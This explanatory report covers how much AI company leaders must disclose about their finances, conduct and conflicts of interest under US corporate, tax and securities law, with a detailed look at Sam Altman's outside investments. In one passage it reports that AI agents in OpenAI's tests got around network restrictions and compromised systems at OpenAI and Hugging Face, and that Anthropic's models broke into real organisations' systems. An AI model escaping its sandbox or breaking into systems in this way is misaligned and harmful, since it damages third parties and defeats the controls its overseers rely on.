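# Disclosure and scrutiny of AI company leaders' conduct and conflicts of interest

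## Why the conduct and interests of AI company leaders are a safety question

A few people run the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems: Sam Altman at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei at Anthropic, which makes Claude; Elon Musk at xAI; and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. They decide how fast to train new models, when to release them and how much money and staff go to safety. Several of them have warned in public that the technology could cause catastrophic harm. The US federal government has mostly left them to manage that risk themselves. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a voluntary system of self-regulation that depends on the public trusting the companies.

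That kind of trust requires evidence, but outsiders know rather little about what these leaders own, how they treat the people around them, and how they decide that a model is safe enough. Some facts come out through disclosure, when a company releases information voluntarily or because the law requires it. Others come out through scrutiny, such as when a board asks questions, a judge orders a company to hand over emails, or an employee talks to a reporter.

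### The legal forms of the main developers

A company's legal form determines much of what it must disclose, and the main developers' forms differ widely. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's entire board and held 26 per cent of its shares after a restructuring in October 2025. The campaign group Not For Private Gain adds that the foundation's right to dismiss those directors is not exclusive. OpenAI has ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, so it has not published a prospectus (Form S-1), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before first selling shares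 to the public. As a tax-exempt body, the foundation does file a Form 990, a yearly public return that lists pay and certain dealings with insiders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the company's directors, and that the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*. xAI belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought it in 2026, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Musk holds 85 per cent of the SpaceX vote, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) declares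 it a "controlled company", a listed company in which one holder can elect most of the board and which may therefore skip some stock-exchange governance rules. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, which Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, classes as a traditional for-profit corporation. Alphabet reports to investors as a group, and its disclosures on pay and shareholdings need not include the people who run one division.

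### Conflicts of interest and related terms

A person who makes decisions for an organisation has a conflict of interest when a private interest could sway a decision, even if it doesn't. Conflicts often arise from related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and its directors, executives or large owners, their close family, or a business in which any of them has an interest. For example, SpaceX bought $131 million worth of Cybertrucks in 2025 from Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, and paid the manufacturer's suggested retail price, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*. The deal may have been fair, but a buyer of that size might have hoped for a discount, and outsiders can ask about it now that they have the figure.

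Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation they serve. A conflict of interest makes the duty of loyalty harder to meet, and the usual response is recusal, which means stepping out of the decision. Disclosure law often refers to "material" facts, which are those important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know them before deciding. Because this test is based on what matters to investors, a fact could matter a good deal for safety and still not be material.

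People who argue about AI executives often confuse having a conflict of interest with acting on it. Altman is one of the largest investors in Helion, a nuclear-fusion startup. In an April 2026 article carried by Mint, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people in reporting that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, although he had recused himself from company decisions about it. OpenAI declined, but took an option to buy Helion's electricity. Altman's stake alone gave him a conflict. It does not prove that the proposal was bad for OpenAI, and the refusal suggests that somebody there weighed it on its merits. The episode also suggests a limit of recusal, which removes a leader from the decision but may leave him free to propose the deal.

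### What reaches the board, the authorities and the public

Three kinds of information are at issue. Financial interests are what a leader owns, earns and owes, and any deals between the company and the leader's other ventures. Personal conduct is how a leader treats other people and whether he or she tells them the truth. Safety-relevant decisions are choices about training, testing, release and spending on safeguards. Each kind may or may not reach three audiences: the board, which can dismiss a leader; the authorities (regulators, prosecutors, courts and legislators); and the public, including investors. The same fact can reach them at different times. For example, Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft prospectus, and the public version followed on 26 October.

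| | The board | The authorities | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial interests** | Some of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt that they knew too little about his startup holdings, Mint reports | The SEC received the confidential draft that Anthropic announced in June 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus gave the first dollar figures for its purchases from Tesla, among them $506 million of batteries, Hindustan Times reports |
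| **Personal conduct** | OpenAI's directors concluded in 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, Stokel-Walker recounts | Some OpenAI staff avoided a chat channel about the Helion proposal, worried that their words might end up in court, Mint reports | An independent review put Altman's dismissal down to a breakdown in trust, Stokel-Walker recounts |
| **Safety-relevant decisions** | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices and can halt a release, Stokel-Walker reports | The White House told AI companies in 2026 that they must report security incidents, VandeHei and Allen report | OpenAI's president said at a conference that a quarter of its production engineers had moved to security work, TheWrap reports |

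Scrutiny can discourage people from sharing information. The employees stayed out of the chat channel because a court might one day read what they wrote, so the company did not hear their opinions of a deal in which its chief executive had a stake.

### The argument from leaders to safety

People who consider the conduct of AI company leaders a safety issue argue that much of AI safety still depends on what those leaders choose to do and on promises that nobody can enforce. On this view, outsiders can rely on those choices and promises only if they can judge the people who make them, so leaders' candour and private incentives matter for safety. Each step of this argument needs some qualification.

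The dependence on discretion is clearest at OpenAI. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The foundation's safety committee can overrule him, as OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum with California's attorney general. Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. Its board has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

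The companies' promises are also loose. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an April 2026 paper, argues that the laboratories define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results, and that no institution can compel them to modify, delay or withdraw a model. That last claim is now dated, since the European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since August. The White House has also said that reporting incidents is "not optional", and in November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to contain experimental systems, which OpenAI disputes. But much of this pressure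 comes after something has gone wrong, and the decision to release a model still lies largely with the company's own leaders.

AI company leaders may have limited freedom to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says the race between laboratories is "not a story about the people". A company can slow its own work but not its competitors', and financial commitments also push it to keep going. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A chief executive with commitments on that scale cannot easily decide to wait.

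Even so, leaders facing the same competition have chosen differently. OpenAI cited safety concerns when it ruled out a listing in 2026, while Anthropic went ahead with its own. According to Ekonomist's *OpenAI CEO’su Sam Altman*, a Turkish report of a Politico interview, Altman said that the world should accept some bad events, short of truly catastrophic ones, for the sake of the technology's benefits, and presented this as a basic disagreement with Amodei. These examples suggest that it makes some difference who is in charge, but they are weak evidence, since a company can cite safety for a delay that suits it anyway. Although Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasize structure, they also ask for a named person on every consequential decision.

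Outsiders would have much less need to judge the character of AI company leaders if they could check whether the companies keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check this for 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments, most of them in 2023. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model and could be stolen, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero might mean that a company did nothing or that it had good reasons to keep its security private, and readers cannot tell which. Outsiders assessing such a promise have little to go on except their opinion of the company and whoever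 runs it.

The same scores give some support to the view that a leader's character is a poor guide to a company's conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, on evidence that extended to about a year after its board had accused Altman of a lack of candour. A leader's frankness with his directors may have little to do with how well the company keeps its public commitments, or the method may mostly have rewarded companies that publish a lot.

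Competitors do not seem much better placed than the public to judge whether an AI company's approach is safe. TheWrap reports that when Altman was asked in November 2026 whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said that he did not know, and that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. As a rival, he had reasons to sow doubt the day before Anthropic's listing, but the second part of his remark was not flattering to OpenAI.

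Governance structures that might reduce the public's need to trust a chief executive tend to require trust in someone else instead. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first ones. Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard in that position not to be dazzled by the potential for profits.

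Inspection by outsiders looks more promising. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Two months later OpenAI announced that researchers from the AI testing organisations METR and Apollo Research would evaluate the safety of its models. If this works, the public will need to know less about either man. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can only inspect and warn, and cannot stop a release.

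Lévesque gives a reason to doubt that forming a view of AI company leaders tells outsiders anything about safety. She compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar-sounding missions but different legal forms, and argues that all three resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of money. If she is right, a more honest chief executive would change little. That weakens the case for examining leaders' conduct, but it gives outsiders more reason to ask what the leaders stand to gain.

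Boards usually pay executives in shares to give them a stake in the company's success, but this standard advice is not much help with safety. Each of Anthropic's seven founders held between 3.6 and 3.7 per cent of its Class A shares before the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, while Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI. An investor would probably prefer Anthropic's arrangement, but it is less clear which is better for safety. A founder with a fortune in shares has a private interest in selling more AI sooner, and may have to weigh that against the public purpose as a director, while a chief executive without shares may look for returns in other companies. Even warnings about danger can be self-interested. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI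 appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

Leaders also cannot disclose what nobody has noticed. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, so even fully honest leaders could not have disclosed the problem in June. OpenAI's eventual disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 records of its own tests, where it found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

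Regulating AI products still leaves safety partly dependent on the conduct of company leaders. Some critics would regulate the product instead of scrutinising the leaders, much as drug regulators assess trial data rather than a drug maker's character. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws of this sort for advanced AI, but the companies help write the rules. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, alleges that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of those state laws and would let the federal government halt training only through a single court, with orders that lapse after 45 days. Amodei, answering a different criticism from Altman, has said that his proposals would slow the leading companies and favour smaller rivals. Product rules also depend on what companies tell the regulator. A duty to report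 incidents works only if somebody inside the company recognises an incident and the people in charge allow it to be reported.

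## What the law makes companies disclose about their leaders

US companies have no general duty to tell the public what their leaders own or how they behave. A company's legal form determines what it must disclose, and several sets of rules can apply to one leader at once. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls a private company. Anthropic moved from the rules for private companies to the stricter rules for listed companies in November 2026.

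### Private companies

Anthropic and the for-profit part of OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs how they handle a leader's conflict of interest. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.) The main provision is section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which creates a safe harbour. If a company approves a conflicted deal in one of the ways the section allows, a court cannot award damages against the director or officer, block the deal or grant other relief because of the conflict.

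The legislature rewrote the section in March 2025. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), a deal with a director or officer can qualify in three ways:

- A majority of the disinterested directors approve it, knowing the material facts and acting in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, the approval must come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors.
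- The shareholders who have no interest in the deal approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders, whoever approved it.

The facts that directors must know now expressly include any part the leader played in starting or negotiating the deal. This partly addresses the weakness of recusal, since a chief executive who suggests a purchase and then leaves the room has to make sure that the board knows about the suggestion as well as the stake. But the fairness route requires no disclosure. A leader who keeps quiet about an interest mainly risks having to defend the price in court, which can happen only if somebody discovers the interest.

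Separate rules apply to deals with a controlling shareholder. Someone with as little as a third of the votes can count as one if they also manage the business and have as much power in practice as a majority owner. Delaware's courts used to defer to the board on such a deal only if both an independent committee and a vote of the other shareholders had approved it. Either is now enough, unless the controller is taking the company private. At listed companies, a director who meets the stock exchange's test of independence counts as disinterested unless a plaintiff produces "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary.

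A shareholder challenged the amendments in a case against Clearway Energy. He argued that the legislature had taken away powers that the state constitution gives to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and that the legislature could not apply the new rules to old deals. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these claims, only under a different standard, and that legislators may decide what relief is available in disputes within a corporation. The amendments therefore apply to deals of any date, except those already before a court on 17 February 2025, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions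 Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025) explains. A founder's 2022 deal with his company could still qualify under them.

Lawyers who advise companies tend to like the result. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026), in *New Day, New Rules*, say it is meant to increase predictability and reduce "excessive litigation". It also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what a private company's board knew, because lawsuits have been one of the few ways to find out. The safe harbour still allows suits claiming that a deal broke the company's own charter or an agreement with a government authority. That could matter at OpenAI because of its memorandum with California's attorney general.

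Delaware law is less strict about the conflict that matters most for safety, which is between a director's financial interest and the company's public purpose. Many directors of public benefit corporations own shares in them, but under the statute, owning shares does not on its own give a director a conflict of interest in balancing profit against that purpose. A founder whose fortune depends on releasing a model this year can therefore vote on whether the model is safe enough without having to declare a conflict.

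Shareholders, who at AI companies include many employees, can ask to see some records under section 220 of the same law. *Delaware Enacts Conflict Transaction Safe Harbors and Curbs Stockholder Inspection Rights* (Aiello, Neuwirth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2025 amendments narrowed this right. The shareholder must state a proper purpose under oath and describe the records with reasonable particularity. The company then has to produce mostly formal records, such as board minutes, papers that went to the board, annual financial statements, and the questionnaires in which directors and officers answer questions about their independence. It can black out unrelated passages and insist on confidentiality. Shareholders normally can't get emails or chat messages unless they show a court a compelling need for them. Directors have much wider access to company records.

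Private companies have to disclose almost nothing to the public. A private company that raises money usually files Form D, a short notice to the SEC that names its directors and executives and states the amount raised. A Delaware public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

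### Nonprofits

Nonprofits publish more about their leaders' pay. On Form 990, a charity lists all its directors and officers and its best-paid staff, and reports what it and related organisations paid each of them. It must also say whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether leaders have to declare their interests every year, and whether it monitors and enforces the policy. Federal tax law does not require such a policy, so a charity may answer no.

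Charities report dealings with insiders on a separate part of the return, Schedule L, which covers loans, grants and business transactions. A charity generally reports its business with an insider if payments exceeded $100,000 in the year, and pay to an insider's relative if it exceeded $10,000. It gives the insider's name, the relationship and the amount. A business counts as an insider only if the charity's leaders and their families own more than 35 per cent of it. The schedule covers the charity's own dealings, so a contract signed by its for-profit subsidiary may not appear.

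The tax on excess benefits helps enforce these rules. If a charity pays its president $3 million for a building worth $2 million, the president owes 25 per cent of the $1 million excess, or $250,000, in tax. A president who does not also return the excess with interest owes a further 200 per cent, or $2 million. Board members who knowingly approved the deal can owe 10 per cent of the excess, up to $20,000 between them. If people without a conflict approve the deal in advance, using evidence of market prices and recording their reasons, the tax authority has to show that the price was unreasonable.

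A charity whose financial year ends in December has until the middle of the following May to file its Form 990, and can extend that to November, so a deal made in January may stay out of public view for 22 months. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets and can act without waiting for the filing. They can demand documents that the public never sees and sue over a director's self-dealing. Members of the public generally cannot sue, so enforcement depends largely on how much interest the attorney general's office takes.

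### Going public

A company that plans to list its shares can send the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. The SEC's staff comment on the draft and the company revises it, sometimes repeatedly. The company must publish the prospectus and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If it gives up on the listing before publishing them, the drafts normally stay confidential.

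The delay can last months. Anthropic announced its draft in June 2026 without giving a price or number of shares, and its prospectus followed 147 days later. Until then, the public could not read about the company's dealings with its insiders, though SEC staff could. Investors had 24 days to read the prospectus before trading began. Confidential review has a reasonable purpose, since it spares a company from showing its finances to competitors before it knows whether it will list.

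Exchanges also set rules about boards, and these are weaker for controlled companies. Nasdaq normally requires most of a company's directors to be independent, and requires independent directors to decide executives' pay and board nominations. A controlled company, in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, can skip those requirements. It still needs an independent audit committee, and an independent body of the board must still review related-party transactions. Anthropic and SpaceX both describe themselves as controlled companies on the covers of their prospectuses.

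### Listed companies

The SEC's rules on what listed companies must say about their leaders are in Regulation S-K. Item 404, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* (eCFR), requires a company to describe any deal that involves more than $120,000 and in which a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. This covers deals made since the start of the company's last financial year and any currently proposed. Related persons are directors, executive officers, owners of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, and the immediate family of any of these. Immediate family means children, stepchildren, parents, stepparents, spouses, siblings and in-laws, plus anyone who shares the household other than a tenant or employee.

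For each deal, the company must name the person and state their interest in the deal, its value and the approximate value of the person's share. It must also describe its procedure for approving such deals and identify any that did not go through that procedure. A prospectus must go back two financial years further than an annual filing.

A company need not report a deal if competitive bidding set the price. A leader's interest also does not count if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, or from a stake in that company that, combined with the holdings of all other related persons, is under 10 per cent.

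The SEC has enforced the rule in cases involving family members. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Reminds Companies to Disclose Related Person Transactions with Family Members* describes a company that paid a civil penalty for failing to disclose what it paid its executives' and directors' relatives, whom it employed in ordinary jobs.

Item 401 covers leaders' legal history. A company must report certain events from the past ten years if they are material to judging the ability or integrity of a director, a nominee for director or an executive officer:

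- a bankruptcy or receivership of the person, or of a business that he or she ran at the time or in the two years before
- a criminal conviction or a pending criminal case, apart from traffic and other minor offences
- a court order that restricts the person from financial activities or from any type of business practice
- an order by a federal or state authority that restricts the person from financial activities for more than 60 days
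- a finding by a court or the SEC that the person broke securities law
- a finding by a court or the commodities regulator that the person broke commodities law
- an order or finding over an alleged breach of securities, commodities, banking or insurance law, or of laws against mail, wire or business fraud
- a sanction by a stock exchange or similar body

The SEC's staff read the bankruptcy entry broadly, saying that a director had to disclose the bankruptcy of a partnership he controlled only through another partnership (SEC, 2008). Otherwise the list is narrow, and it omits private lawsuits that the parties settle, harassment complaints, and a board's conclusion that its chief executive misled it. Securities Lawyer 101's *Understanding Regulation S-K Item 401 Officer and Director Disclosure Requirements* (2026) calls the resulting disclosure a factual account rather than a general statement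 about character.

Item 402 requires tables of pay, including shares, bonuses and perquisites such as personal flights. They cover the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the three other best-paid executive officers and up to two who have left. On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to limit the tables to the chief executive and chief financial officer, and to raise the level at which a company must report an executive's perquisites from $10,000 to $150,000 a year. Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026) points out that, under the proposal, a company could also stop reporting the cost of round-the-clock security for its chief executive if it decided, reasonably and in good faith, that the security was part of the job.

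The SEC estimates that its proposal would save companies a total of about $1.64 billion a year, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). Investors had supported the current rules more than companies had, though they too found the tables repetitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The loss of information could be considerable at an AI developer, which would no longer have to publish the pay of its president or chief scientist, even though that person may have more say over a model than the chief financial officer does. The proposal would also delete the rule that a company must discuss pay practices reasonably likely to do it material harm, according to Holland & Knight. A bonus for releasing a model early might be one such practice. The SEC has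 not yet adopted the changes. If it did so in 2027, Morrison Foerster expects that companies could first use them in 2028 and would have to from 2029.

Item 406 requires a company to say whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and senior finance officers, and to explain why if it has none. The code should cover conflicts of interest, prompt internal reporting of violations and accountability for following it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 229.407* (2021) requires the company to file the code with the SEC, post it online or promise a copy to anyone who asks. If the company excuses one of these officers from the code, it must announce the waiver within four business days, but a board can often avoid a waiver by approving the conflict under the code's own procedure.

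Insiders' most visible holdings are those in their own company. Directors, executive officers and owners of more than 10 per cent of its shares must report most trades in them within two business days. The company also publishes a table of its leaders' shareholdings, noting any shares pledged as security for loans, according to the rule's text at FindLaw. Pledges matter because a leader who has borrowed against his shares has an extra reason to keep their price up. These disclosures cover only the leader's own company, not his stakes in its suppliers.

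### One contract under three sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows how much the legal form matters. The chief executive of an AI developer owns 10 per cent of a firm that makes cooling equipment. On 1 June 2027 the developer signs a $50 million contract with that firm. The developer's financial year ends in December, and nobody else at the developer has a stake in the supplier.

| | Who learns before signing | When the public learns | What the public can read |
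|---|---|---|---|
| **Private company** | The disinterested directors, if the chief executive wants the protection of their approval | Never, unless the company later files a prospectus or the facts leak | Nothing |
| **Nonprofit** | The board, if the organisation has a conflict policy and the chief executive follows it | The return for 2027 is due in May 2028, or November with an extension | Probably nothing about the stake, since 10 per cent is below the 35 per cent line |
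| **Listed company** | The audit committee or another independent group of directors | By the end of April 2028, or within days if the contract is important enough to need its own announcement | The chief executive's name and stake, the $50 million total and an interest of about $5 million |

The listed company's duty to disclose is narrow. The company could have left the deal out if the chief executive had owned 9.9 per cent of the supplier, just below the 10 per cent threshold. It could also have left it out if the supplier had won the contract through competitive bidding, although a chief executive may have had some influence over what the company put out to tender.

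The private company might have to disclose its contract later, in a prospectus, which covers the last three financial years. If it filed one by the end of 2030, it would have to describe the contract. If it waited until 2031 and had finished paying by the end of 2027, the contract would fall outside that period.

The nonprofit's result is the strangest because it has the most public purpose but discloses less about this deal than a listed company would. A state attorney general could still ask about the deal, but would need a reason to investigate.

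### What falls outside the rules

Most of these duties do not extend below executive officers, meaning the president, the heads of main divisions or functions, and others who make policy for the company. Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024) notes that leading a wholly owned subsidiary does not by itself make someone a related person. Disclosure about the leaders of xAI, inside SpaceX, or Google DeepMind, inside Alphabet, therefore depends largely on whether the parent regards them as its own policy-makers. A company going public must also identify "significant employees", and the SEC's rule gives research scientists as an example. But the company does not have to report legal proceedings involving these employees, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Navigating SEC Disclosures Director and Executive Officer Information*. If a safety researcher who tests models before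 release owned part of the firm that supplies the tests, no filing would have to mention it.

Proposed deals that fall through also tend to go undisclosed. Item 404 covers proposed transactions, but only those still under consideration when the company files. If a chief executive suggests in May that the company invest in his startup and the board refuses in August, the company can leave the suggestion out of its filing the next spring. Investors might well want to know about the suggestion, perhaps more than about a routine purchase that went through.

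Interests held through funds are harder to see. If a company does business with an investment partnership, a leader who is only a limited partner (a passive investor) has no reportable interest if all related persons together hold less than 10 per cent. Layers of ownership also dilute a stake. A leader with 20 per cent of a fund that owns 40 per cent of a supplier has, proportionally, 8 per cent of the supplier. That share of a $50 million contract is worth about $4 million, over 30 times the dollar threshold, and the company may still not have to report it.

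The widest gap is conduct that investors would not consider material. For example, Items 401 to 406 do not clearly require a company to disclose that its chief executive misled colleagues about a safety test. Other rules on material facts might apply if the lie put the company's business at serious risk, but the company's own executives and lawyers are usually the first to judge whether it did. State AI safety laws create some separate duties, but these mostly concern models rather than the people who run the company.

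### Listing rules elsewhere

Other markets require companies to disclose large insider deals sooner. The United Kingdom's listing rules require a company to announce a related-party transaction as soon as it has agreed the terms, if the deal reaches 5 per cent of the company's size on any of several tests. The board must approve the deal without the conflicted director, and an outside adviser must confirm that it is fair and reasonable. EU law requires companies to announce material deals by the time they are signed, and each member state defines "material". Hong Kong goes further by generally requiring a vote of the independent shareholders on deals that reach 5 per cent, and by covering the directors and chief executives of significant subsidiaries, whom the US rule can miss.

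Probably none of them would cover the cooling contract. In Britain and Hong Kong, a supplier generally counts as a director's associate only if the director and family control 30 per cent of it. Hong Kong also exempts deals worth less than 0.1 per cent of the company on its size tests, and $50 million is below that line for any developer that measures more than $50 billion. The US threshold is $120,000 however large the company, and for smaller listed companies it is one per cent of average total assets if that is less. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested in January 2026 that the agency might raise the threshold or replace it with a test of materiality, according to Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Describes Various Areas For Disclosure Reform* (2026). A company the size of Anthropic might then no longer have to disclose a $50 million contract with the chief executive's supplier.

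## Sam Altman's outside investments and OpenAI's handling of them

OpenAI is a private company, so it has never had to publish a list of what its chief executive owns. Most of what outsiders know about Sam Altman's investments comes from journalists and from a document that Elon Musk's lawyers showed in court in May 2026. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI but has had large stakes in several companies that do business with it.

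### Altman's pay, portfolio and borrowing

Altman earns very little from OpenAI for someone in his job. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024) put his salary at $65,000 a year. Mint reports $66,000 for 2024, and NDTV Profit gives a more recent figure of about $76,000. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying he has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI through an old investment connected with Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he used to run.

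Altman has said he went without OpenAI shares because he did not want the lure of wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI, Jin and colleagues report. He has also said he did not need the money, according to The Information.

Altman's fortune comes from start-ups. By the age of 38 he had made around 400 investments, many of them through Hydrazine Capital, a venture firm he founded that also invested money for others, such as Peter Thiel. Hydrazine has since become a family office that manages his and his husband's wealth.

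Altman has also borrowed against these investments. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026, in an article carried by Mint, that he pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line and uses the money to invest in more companies. Start-up shares have no daily market price, so people usually value them by the company's latest funding round. If JPMorgan does the same, a round at a higher price could let Altman borrow more without selling anything. That would give him a reason to want higher valuations even for companies whose shares he plans to keep.

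Estimates of Altman's wealth are hard to reconcile. Forbes put the total at $3.3 billion in September 2026, according to Ámbito's *¿Quién es el cofundador de OpenAI que debutó en la lista Forbes* (2026). But 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese account of a Journal investigation from June, puts his stake in the fusion company Helion alone at $4.1 billion or more. His debts might explain the gap, or Forbes may have valued Helion more cautiously. If most of his wealth were in shares of a listed company that he ran, anyone could calculate their value from public figures.

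### The companies that deal with OpenAI

The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 worried about how little they knew of his holdings. The public did not learn the dollar values of most of them until 12 May 2026, when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Altman in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had held shares, with the value of each stake at the end of 2025.

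According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), Altman's largest stakes were $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. The list also included the chip maker Cerebras, the social media company Reddit, the device maker Humane, the drug developer Formation Bio, the personnel-software company Lattice, and Software Applications, which makes AI software.

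The table covers the main companies on that list, plus two that were not on it: the rocket maker Stoke Space and Merge Labs, which is developing a link between brains and computers.

| Company | Altman's interest | What OpenAI did | His part in the deal | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helion** | Roughly a third of the company, worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025 | Signed power agreements but refused to invest | Suggested working with Helion and, the Journal reports, investing in it; says he stepped out of the approvals | Press reports, then his testimony |
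| **Stripe** | $633 million | Did business with it | Testified in general terms that he stepped out of key discussions with companies he had invested in | The Information named the investment; the court list gave its value |
| **Retro Biosciences** | $258 million | Formed a partnership | The same general testimony | The court list gave the value |
| **Reddit** | Over $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | Signed a content deal worth $200 million | Took part in the negotiations, with final approval left to the board | SEC filings in 2024 |
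| **Cerebras** | $3.2 million at the end of 2025 | Agreed to a $10 billion computing deal | The same general testimony | The Information named the investment; the court list gave its value |
| **Stoke Space** | A stake of unknown size, held through Hydrazine | Discussed buying or controlling the company, and later a launch agreement | Proposed the tie-up himself, the Journal reports | The Journal's report of April 2026 |
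| **Merge Labs** | A board seat but no shares, according to his spokesperson | Invested in it | Helped to start the company | OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 |

The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much a deal matters to OpenAI. Altman's Cerebras shares were worth a tiny fraction of the $10 billion contract, and he had started investing in the company in 2017, long before the deal. Cerebras listed its shares two days after his testimony. Fahrutdinov, in *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO*, describes a large paper profit for him. OpenAI stood to gain far more, with a windfall from the listing that could eventually top $5 billion, as Weinberg reports in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers*. It's hard to argue that OpenAI made a deal on those terms because of Altman's small stake.

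The Reddit deal is more awkward for Altman. In May 2024, about two months after Reddit's listing, OpenAI agreed to pay for Reddit's content while Altman still had a large holding in the company. Molo said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman answered that other people were in the room, that the board was to approve any final terms, and that this was a standard recusal. He also said that the deal came out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, according to GeekWire. That is a reasonable explanation for wanting his help, but a person who negotiates the price has not recused himself in the ordinary sense, even if the board approves the final terms.

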